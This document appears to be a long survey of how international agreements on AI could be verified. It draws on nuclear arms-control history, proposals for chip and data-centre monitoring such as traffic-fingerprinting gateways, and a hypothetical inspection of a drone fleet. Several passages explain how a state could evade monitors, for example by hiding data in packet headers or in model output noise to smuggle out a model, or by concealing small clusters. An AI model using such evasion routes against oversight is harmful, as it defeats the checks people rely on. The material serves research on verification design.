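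The result still depends heavily on judgement. Only two cases support the prediction about the best prospects, and both concern the same two countries. The researchers rated each technology simply "high" or "low", and they already knew how the negotiations had ended. They date the change in space technology to 1970, between the successful treaty and the failed talks. There are sound technical reasons for that date, but knowing the outcomes may also have influenced their choice.

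Whether chemical technology fits the theory depends on a single rating. Civilian industry uses chemicals everywhere, but armies have had only narrow uses for chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe gave more weight to the military side, so they placed chemistry among the technologies with few uses. If they had given more weight to industry, the Chemical Weapons Convention would have fallen in the dead zone, and its thousands of completed inspections would have counted against the theory.

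### Why models and data centres need separate answers

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike, and governments will fear that access to one algorithm could reveal weaknesses in many others. They suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. For example, a rule might forbid drones from crossing a certain border, whatever software they carry. But the other side can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

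AI was not one of the 24 technologies, so this is a forecast from other cases. The nearest evidence is in the appendix, which rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Vacuum pumps get the same ratings. According to the appendix, states have never seriously considered agreements to limit such technologies. Yet nuclear suppliers have agreed to control exports of certain vacuum pumps, and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed to control exports of some computers. These agreements restrict who can buy the goods without limiting what members may own, but the appendix elsewhere counts multilateral export controls as arms-control agreements.

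A model does badly on all four tests of distinguishability. The file's appearance doesn't reveal its purpose, developers train military and civilian models in much the same way, both run on ordinary computers, and fine-tuning can quickly adapt one to the other's purpose. But a drone at an air base is clearly military, so to check the claim about the drone fleet, an inspector has to tell a permitted narrow model from a forbidden general one. The size of the file and the drone's memory can help with that, which makes detection difficult but less hopeless than the rating suggests.

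Integration depends on how much of the drone the inspector sees. A vehicle-recognition model made for one type of drone has few other uses, and its hash reveals almost nothing about other weapons. The computer that runs it may hold maps, radio settings and flight software that the air force also uses in other aircraft. A host could therefore let inspectors check one file much more easily than let them search the whole machine, but only a full search would show whether a second model is on board.

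Data centres are easier to find than models, but an outside observer can't see what the chips are doing. Daley therefore places large clusters of AI chips between missile silos and biotechnology. The same cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency. Inspectors who studied its records might learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis or how a leading company trains its models.

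An agreement could remove part of this difficulty by limiting the computing power used in any training run, because inspectors would then not need to know whether a run was military. But they would still see a highly integrated facility, so the host would still fear disclosure.

Governments could also make the technology itself easier to inspect. Armed forces moved missiles into silos for their own reasons, and this made the missiles easy to recognise. An air force could deliberately give its drones a computer with too little memory to run any useful general model, and use that design nowhere else. Inspectors could then check a visible feature while learning little about other aircraft. The drone would be less capable, however, and its computer harder to upgrade.

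### What the nuclear record says about success and cost

Baker is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe because nuclear facilities also mix civilian and military uses and contain valuable secrets, yet states inspect them. In his 2023 study, which he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, he examined three groups of agreements: promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, US-Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Some earlier, weaker systems did fail, most seriously in Iraq.

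The record provides limited evidence of how well inspections work, because they are tested only when a state tries to evade them. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only Iran did so while applying the stronger inspection rules of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors found traces of undeclared work there but could not establish the details.

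Baker found only one accusation of a serious secret violation under the three US-Russian treaties with extensive verification. Russia developed a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, and the United States accused it about five years after development began. Baker tentatively considers this soon enough, since Russia reportedly still had fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. But the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence detected the violation without them. The sensors that monitor nuclear tests detected all six North Korean explosions. North Korea announced its tests, so these detections are little evidence of how well the network would detect an explosion that a state had tried to muffle.

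The nuclear inspectors also relied on intelligence agencies. According to Baker, the IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on intelligence tips, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. An AI inspectorate would probably need tips too, because satellite photographs would not show that someone had installed a forbidden model on a drone.

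Baker's cost estimate covers AI chips in data centres. He first compares the number of visits needed with the number the IAEA already makes. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, when estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from about 100 to 1,000. Several visits a year to each of a few hundred sites would therefore have a precedent.

He then estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. He assumes that the world has 2.5 billion relevant chips and that a serious violation would need 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors who picked chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 100,000 if they examined about 58,000:

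2.303 × 2,500,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 57,575

The 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, which comes from accepting a one-in-ten chance of missing every chip involved in a violation. If a violation needed only 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000. By Baker's rough count, nuclear inspectors examine 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year.

Finally, he estimates the output lost while facilities stop work for inspections, which is about 0.006% of the world economy for AI and 0.002% for nuclear safeguards. For the AI figure, he deliberately makes the extreme assumption that AI chips produce all of the world's output.

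Baker warns that these calculations are extremely rough. They exclude the cost of designing and making chips with built-in verification features. They also assume that an inspector can recognise a chip someone has tampered with, and that the list she picks from is complete. Still, they are enough to show that the number of inspections need not be the main obstacle for data centres.

His optimism depends more on preparation. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, when governments would have considered unannounced inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. In the 1990s, the IAEA's improvements spread faster where its existing powers allowed them than where national legislatures had to approve them. An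 early AI agreement would therefore benefit from rules that let inspectors adopt new methods without a new treaty.

Baker found no nuclear precedent for detecting a violation by examining software or a model. His comparison therefore supports inspections of chips and data centres, but it offers little help with inspecting a drone that already carries a trained model.

### Agreements without inspectors

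*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. Its first conclusion, based largely on the Biological Weapons Convention, is that international agreements need strong verification. That convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, which employed over 50,000 people. Western governments learned the programme's size only after one of its scientists defected in 1989 and another in 1992.

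Governments later negotiated an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. The American ambassador objected that cheats could still hide their work in facilities they did not have to declare. American officials also worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect both problems in the dead zone. Daley points out that governments also disagreed about export controls and research on defences against biological weapons, so technology was not the only obstacle.

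Five cases are too few to show how much inspections contribute. Inspectors might have missed Biopreparat, as they missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme. Wasil and colleagues also say the power to conduct challenge inspections has played a crucial role in making the chemical treaty effective, although no state has ever requested one. Comparing treaty texts and well-known violations can't show whether the unused right deterred anybody.

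The comparative studies are more useful on why states join agreements and what happens after a violation. The nuclear and chemical agencies help their members use the technology peacefully, which gives governments a reason to accept inspections. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to useful civilian models, but many of these would be the same general models that the agreement would be trying to keep out of drones.

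Neither agency has much power to punish a violator. The chemical treaty's members can suspend a state's rights in the organisation, as they did with Syria in 2021. Only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and a permanent member can veto them to protect an ally. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a similar weakness because it decides by consensus, and Russia has used its membership to hold up changes to the control lists. An AI agreement would need frequent changes to its technical rules, so giving every member a veto could quickly make it obsolete.

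### What treaty counts can and can't show

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 specialists, early-career researchers and students spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI, and some of the teams published short articles. Their work covers many more treaties than Wasil and colleagues compared, but it is a quick first analysis.

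Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used data on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and an international body supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body supplied them 47.4% of the time. In a large group of states, it would be hard to arrange for every member to inspect every other, and it is harder for a government to dismiss a neutral inspectorate's findings as politically motivated.

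International bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send data automatically, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that an AI agreement should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with site visits as a backup. They propose collecting data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services.

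These ratios rest on small numbers. The database has only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9% of those in two-party treaties can be no more than four. Classifying two of them differently could have made the tenfold gap much larger or smaller. Mechanisms in the same treaty are also not independent, because the same negotiators chose them together. The preference for remote monitoring may depend more on what the agencies watch than on who employs the inspectors. A camera is useful in a store of nuclear fuel, where nothing should move, but would be much less useful on a drone whose software changes every month.

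The same team proposes that unusual patterns in computing should trigger inspections automatically. No government would have to make an accusation. The need for one has been a serious obstacle under the Chemical Weapons Convention, especially when the suspect has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger could work for a data centre that suddenly used far more electricity than it had declared. But somebody would have to set the threshold, and false alarms could soon overwork the inspectors or frustrate their hosts. A trigger for drones would be harder to find, because copying a model onto a drone hardly changes its power use, and an alarm that reacted to every software change would go off at each routine update.

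*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers a larger set of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a duty to report or consult. Seventeen agreements from the 1990s included independent verification, but none from the following decade did. States have therefore often signed arms-control agreements without accepting inspectors, and they could easily do the same with an AI agreement.

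The figure of zero for the 2000s depends on what counts as a new verified agreement. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty making their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Baker notes that it requires members to accept IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol. The researchers may have left it out because the inspections already existed, but the treaty still created an obligation for the countries that joined.

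A third study, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tried to measure the strength of verification by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START scored highest, at 58.69. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the others, but the researchers found that political conditions explained the exceptions better than the weapons' danger did. The highest scores went mainly to treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, in which each side could demand the same access it gave.

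The researchers chose the weights, and some of the results are odd. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, scored 18.82, while the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its main members send observers to any station on the continent at any time, scored 17.35. The scoring system probably overweights the number of provisions and underweights what inspectors can do. Readers can change the weights in an online tool, which is a sensible remedy, but the two decimal places suggest more precision than the method has.

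All three analyses have a more basic limitation, because a database of agreements leaves out failed negotiations. It can show what kinds of inspection appear in signed treaties, but not how often a demand for inspection prevented a treaty. It would omit the anti-satellite talks and the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Vaynman and Volpe did include failed talks, but they could not include negotiations that governments never began because they expected them to fail.

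Studies that apply nuclear history to AI have a similar bias. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 of them and included only works that drew lessons for AI from a nuclear case or theory. People who thought the comparison was worthless had less reason to write such a study. They commonly object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, that it is harder to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can be valuable even when the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI and why.

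### Who decides how much checking is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the suspicious sites. No scientist had calculated that three visits were too few or that seven were enough. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

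Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification whose work Daley discusses, argues that the standard for adequate verification is always partly a political choice. Scientists can estimate what an instrument will miss, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept, and some use the uncertainty to defeat agreements they dislike. During the test-ban debate, scientists showed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that the geology would suit a state trying to cheat, and treated any chance of undetected cheating as unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the work secret. Both sides used real science, but it did not settle how much risk to accept.

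A similar argument could arise over drones. Suppose 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 carry a forbidden model. If inspectors examine 44 at random with a perfect test, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only 10 carry it, they must examine about 205 for the same chance. Statistics can't determine whether 10 such drones would be militarily significant or whether a 90% chance is high enough. An opponent of the agreement could always ask whether inspectors would detect a smaller number, such as five drones or even one.

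If political choice matters this much, the technical features that Vaynman and Volpe measured can't determine the outcome alone, and the two scholars don't claim otherwise. But the officials whose papers they quote sometimes had reasons to exaggerate verification problems, and a researcher reading those papers decades later can't easily tell a real obstacle from an excuse.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, says that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also extract secrets from data about permitted ones. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its equipment is, particularly if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The host also has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored data in ten years, with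 better software.

In the earlier example, a better method cut the number of visits needed from 10 to 4, which made agreement possible. Daley's argument implies that the same method might also cut the number the host could tolerate from 6 to 3. The host would then restrict access, its rival would become less certain of the host's compliance, and the rival's politicians would demand more access, which would increase the host's fear of spying.

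This argument is plausible but untested, since no AI agreement exists. Nuclear experience gives some reason to think careful rules can limit the fear. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA history that reported no proven leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. But the agency was judging its own record, and it mostly handled information about nuclear material, which reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

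Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that the host can check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. Researchers have begun to measure how much a few verification tasks disclose, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a determined state. For a drone, filterability would favour a reading device that shows only "yes" or "no", stores nothing and stays with the host after the inspection. The parties would also have to limit how often inspectors could use it, because many harmless answers can together reveal a secret.

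Daley also wants rivals to test verification methods together before they negotiate, so that neither can invent a technical objection at the last moment. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, working for two decades on methods that governments later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or in parallel national exercises. Retired drones would be a good place to start because their owners would have fewer secrets to protect.

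## Technical studies: inspection methods designed or tested for AI

Most inspection methods for AI are still only proposals. Researchers have tested some of the parts, usually in simulation or with cooperative computer owners. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested. Most of the designs are meant for the large data centres where companies train the leading models, not for weapons.

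The lead author is the Baker who studied nuclear verification in 2023. The new paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not had formal peer review. It covers computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and divides the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the declared models and outputs come from the work the owner describes?
- Do those models have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test?
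- Did the known data centres do anything else?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or scattered chips that could work together?

The first two questions test whether a declaration is correct, and the last two whether it is complete.

### Six layers, three of them nearly ready

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of answering these questions, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
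|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a trustworthy record of what it runs | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
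| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Violators will probably be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The paper suggests that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses. If three independent layers each missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight.

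The three layers closest to ready aren't fully independent, though. A government that kept its secret project small and staffed it with loyal people would weaken all of them at once, because there would be fewer potential whistleblowers, interviewees and informants.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar view of readiness in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They add that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, without new technology, to count the chips and install cameras that would show whether any are removed. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research first, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

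One of their more hopeful estimates concerned a secure processor attached to an AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip communicated with, and its casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) still put such devices in a category that lacks working prototypes. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. For meters built into the chips, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them.

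Attestation is more developed, and some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode in which they run only approved code and neither party can see the other's data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this mode to confirm that inspectors are testing the same model that the owner deploys. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

### Accounting for every chip-day

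Many of these methods help show that a data centre has no computing time left over for a banned project. Inspectors first need to know how many chips exist and where they are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because so few companies make chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain.

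The owner then keeps a register of every job the chips do, and inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs on a computer both sides trust. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, which has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 285,000, there are 15,000 left. A banned training run that needed 100,000 chip-days could fit into gaps of that size within seven months:

100,000 ÷ 15,000 = 6.7 months

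Verifying 95% of the work is therefore not enough unless inspectors also add up the gaps over time.

A cheaper method is to recognise training from signals such as power use and network traffic, without inspecting the work itself. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using records from a cooperative computing centre. That may still be too low for an inspectorate. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were banned, a classifier that judged both banned and permitted jobs correctly 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of the banned ones and raise about 50 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested how accurate such classifiers are when an owner disguises a training run as something else.

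Scher and Thiergart also propose making large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text answers to customers but too slow for the constant exchange of updates that training requires. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to read any code. Researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, which weakens this method.

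### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) gives a detailed design for one of the missing verification methods. It addresses the third of the four questions, whether a known data centre has done undeclared work. An owner who secretly trains a model there usually wants to move it elsewhere, so the design puts a gateway on every connection between the cluster and the outside world. The design works in five steps.

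1. **Capture.** All traffic passes through the gateway, normally at a point where the data centre has already removed the outer layer of encryption.
2. **Cleaning.** Each packet of data has a header with details such as port numbers, and an owner could choose these to spell out a hidden message. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't serve as a code.
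3. **Hash and timestamp.** A processor computes a hash for each batch of packets and sends only the hash to the inspectors. Both sides note when it arrives. The owner stores the data itself.
4. **Challenge.** Weeks or months later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner must send the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, where the inspectors can't read them.
5. **Comparison.** The facility repeats the declared work, rebuilds the packets and hashes them again. If the new hash matches the old one, the traffic is what the declared work would have produced.

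The paper specifies the equipment for the first three steps. It leaves others to design the secure facility and to determine whether the declared work was allowed.

The warhead detectors described earlier raised the problem of which side examines a device last. The gateway avoids this problem by using no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive optical splitters send each side a copy of the light in a fibre, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave and the inspectors can confirm that the cleaning was done properly. Neither side can choose the random numbers, because each commits to its own number before they reveal and combine the two.

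Random challenges keep the work manageable. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 challenges would give the inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ = 0.96

Storage is affordable too. In the worst case the designers considered, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1.26 billion gigabytes of records a year. The hard drives to store them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

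Nobody has reported building the gateway. A simulation written in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, while the 100,000-chip cluster would send out about 320,000. Existing equipment narrows this gap, since others have built traffic cleaners that run at 100,000 megabits a second, and stock exchanges already use similar network taps. The designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Until someone builds one and specialists try to defeat it, the only evidence for the complete system is the argument that its parts should work together.

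### What could still get out

The design's most important assumption is that data can leave the building only through the gateway. It does not cover the guards needed to stop anyone carrying out a drive, or the sensors needed to detect hidden radio transmitters or signals sent along the power lines.

Some information could also leave through the gateway in the model's own answers. The same model given the same question can produce slightly different results on different chips, so the inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and an owner could use these to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that amounts to:

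200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

A 1,000-gigabyte model could leave the cluster in under three days. The general model small enough for a drone, at 1.5 gigabytes (12 billion bits), would take only five minutes. These times assume the worst case, in which the cluster is fully occupied and the owner controls every answer. If the owner controlled 1% of the answers, the small model would take a little over eight hours.

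Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this channel. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for this, which reportedly slows its models very little. The other known leaks are much smaller. For example, an owner could send only about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures.

Timing is another weakness. The challenge comes after the traffic has left, so inspectors may discover a violation only when copies of the model are already elsewhere. Daley argues that detecting a banned run at that stage provides "information, not a warning", and wants checks during training as well.

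*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, an undated working draft by Cankaya, fits the network taps into a larger system and explains why that system need not be perfect. A government that has signed an agreement wants its cheating to stay secret, and a single failed attempt may expose it. Inspectors can therefore rely on random samples and several imperfect barriers. But a failed match might also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping one bit in memory. If the owner can always blame a malfunction, the threat of exposure deters much less. The agreement also won't last if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but does not specify what these should be.

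### How much a check gives away

Sending only hashes does not fully protect the owner's data. Nobody can calculate the original data from a hash, but an inspector can guess the data, hash the guess and see whether it matches. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, inspectors could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and use them to read every answer the model gave. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector with one specialised chip could recover sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, so they recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing larger batches.

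Daley cites early research on leakage, which is what inspectors learn beyond the agreed answer. This research demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but not across a whole inspection system.

The ideal tool would be a zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a statement without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines how far such proofs could be used to check an AI system's conclusions. In one example, an AI system uses medical records to assess whether an employee is fit for work, and the employer wants to check the assessment without seeing the records. Ideally the check would also be much quicker than the original calculation, but earlier results limit how quick it can be when the calculation depends on answers from an outside source, even if nothing has to stay secret. This work is theoretical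 and still far from a tool that inspectors could use at a data centre. Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback for when the technology matures.

### Finding a data centre nobody declared

Inspectors can use gateways and meters only in buildings they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can still find most data centres with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power, provided the owner isn't hiding them. Smaller data centres are much harder to detect.

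The figure depends mainly on cooling. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |

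The figure comes from a small test. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed four with capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Finding every large data centre also doesn't show how many factories or hospitals the program would wrongly flag, which matters to an inspectorate searching a whole country.

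Concealment makes detection less certain even for large sites. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres for only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

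For a model that fits in a drone, even the container is big enough. Training the 3-billion-weight general model from the export-control example takes about 1.8 × 10²³ calculations. If each H100 manages 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, 100 of them need:

1.8 × 10²³ ÷ (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 4.5 million seconds, or 52 days

A government could therefore train such a model in less than two months with equipment that looks from above like ordinary air-conditioning, or it could download one instead.

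### Verifying a ban on research

Some proposed agreements would restrict AI research as well as large training runs, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such restrictions. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, five target the use of known chips, and three aim to stop the spread of capable models and methods. Scher notes that five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

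Scher ranked the ideas on the list by informal judgement and didn't test any of them. Many have precedents elsewhere. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similarly placing full-time auditors inside leading AI companies. These auditors could watch daily work, which visiting inspectors can't, but they would also see more of the company's secrets.

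Research is harder to detect than training because it can require so little computing power. Scher cites a study of the methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. One of his better ideas is to require code review for every large training run. A secret group that discovers a new training method on a few chips will probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors are likely to be watching large clusters. An unfamiliar method in the code could then expose the hidden research. The review would fail if the group also had a large secret data centre, or if it wanted only a small model.

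Scher bases his list on a draft treaty he helped to write, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would require monitoring of clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the smallest clusters that outsiders can reliably find. The United States and China would each run their own verification and support a shared technical body. Staff who leak secrets would face criminal penalties, but these would do little to reassure a Chinese laboratory worried about American spying, because the draft also forbids the shared body to filter what it passes to the American government.

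### What governments can already check

Existing rules give governments much less access than these proposals would. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only with the developer's agreement.

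Ansari points out that all three approaches depended on figures the developers reported themselves. None included an independent technical way to check how much computing a developer had used or whether it had left out a training run. The British tests give outsiders some access to a model, which a report does not, but a developer can decline to take part. The tests also don't show whether the developer has another model it didn't submit.

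### How much of this reaches a drone

Baker and colleagues limited their study to computing on thousands of chips, partly to leave smaller users alone. A drone with one small computer falls far outside that scope. The computer's power use would not stand out from the power the drone needs to fly, and inspectors could not rely on computing time being scarce, because the computer is idle whenever the drone is on the ground.

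The traffic gateway would fail for a more basic reason. It detects secret work when the results leave the building as data, but a model on a drone can produce its result by turning the aircraft towards a target. If the drone sent nothing by radio, a recording of the link would contain no output to compare with the declared model.

Some of the methods could still be adapted. Many chips can already refuse to start software that lacks an approved digital signature, and Scher proposes a similar lock that would let AI chips run only approved models. On a drone, such a lock would directly address the claim about its software. But he warns that the nearest precedent, the locks that film and music companies put on digital files, has a poor record. An air force that owns the drone would be harder to stop than a customer at home, because it has its own engineers and would have years to work on the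 lock.

If a drone stored its camera images and the model's answers, inspectors could also re-run a sample of its flight records, as they could with test logs. But a second model could have run alongside the declared one without leaving an entry in those records.

The political obstacles may be worse than the technical ones. The University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found workable ways to verify some international agreements on AI, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But it predicts severe political challenges for detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons.

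Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence depend least on the size of the computer. People have to choose the model, adapt it to the drone, load it and teach crews to use it, and any of them might talk. A secret fleet of 1,000 aircraft at several bases would probably involve more such people than a secret laboratory. But if the air force sent the model to every drone in a routine update, the technicians at the bases might not know what they had installed.

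## A worked example: inspecting the software of a deployed drone fleet

In this hypothetical case, two rival states agree that each may deploy 1,000 declared drones. The drones may carry only one declared AI model, a narrow one for navigating and recognising targets. Inspectors from one state visit the other to check its fleet. One earlier proposal for AI inspections also started from military drones.

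### Opening only part of a drone

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks how inspectors could tell whether a drone contains AI and which functions that AI could command. It treats a drone as a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release, and argues that inspectors need to see only the ones the rules concern. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all the software, which few armed forces would allow.

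Under his plan, the owner opens the regulated subsystems to inspectors as "verification zones". The rest, usually including the operating system, stays closed in "quarantine zones", which inspectors assume contain AI. If the rule is that only a human may decide to fire, inspectors examine the weapon-release subsystem and trace where its commands come from. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, they can't confirm that a human is in control. A small program called a checkpoint could make the tracing easier by passing only authorised commands between zones. It might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block any order to fire.

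Mittelsteadt acknowledged that the subsystems of existing drones may be too interconnected to divide this way. Checkpoints could also slow a drone down, and opening its code could help hackers. He expected armed forces to make the changes gradually, as they designed new systems.

His plan suits a rule about what AI may do, but the agreement in this example limits which models a drone may carry. A forbidden model could be stored anywhere in the drone, including the quarantine zones, so inspectors would need the full search he wanted to avoid. Negotiators who care mainly about the decision to fire might do better to ban AI control of that function.

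### What later research changes

Mittelsteadt also suggested looking for AI chips, because a subsystem with no such chip and no connection to one is probably not under AI control. He cited a forecast that specialised chips would soon run most AI, but conceded that a small drone might run its AI on an ordinary processor. This check is of little use in the example, since the permitted model may need an AI chip too. Small hardware is also a weaker sign of a narrow model than it was in 2021. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a security check for on-device language models with billions of weights, so engineers already expect such models to run outside data centres.

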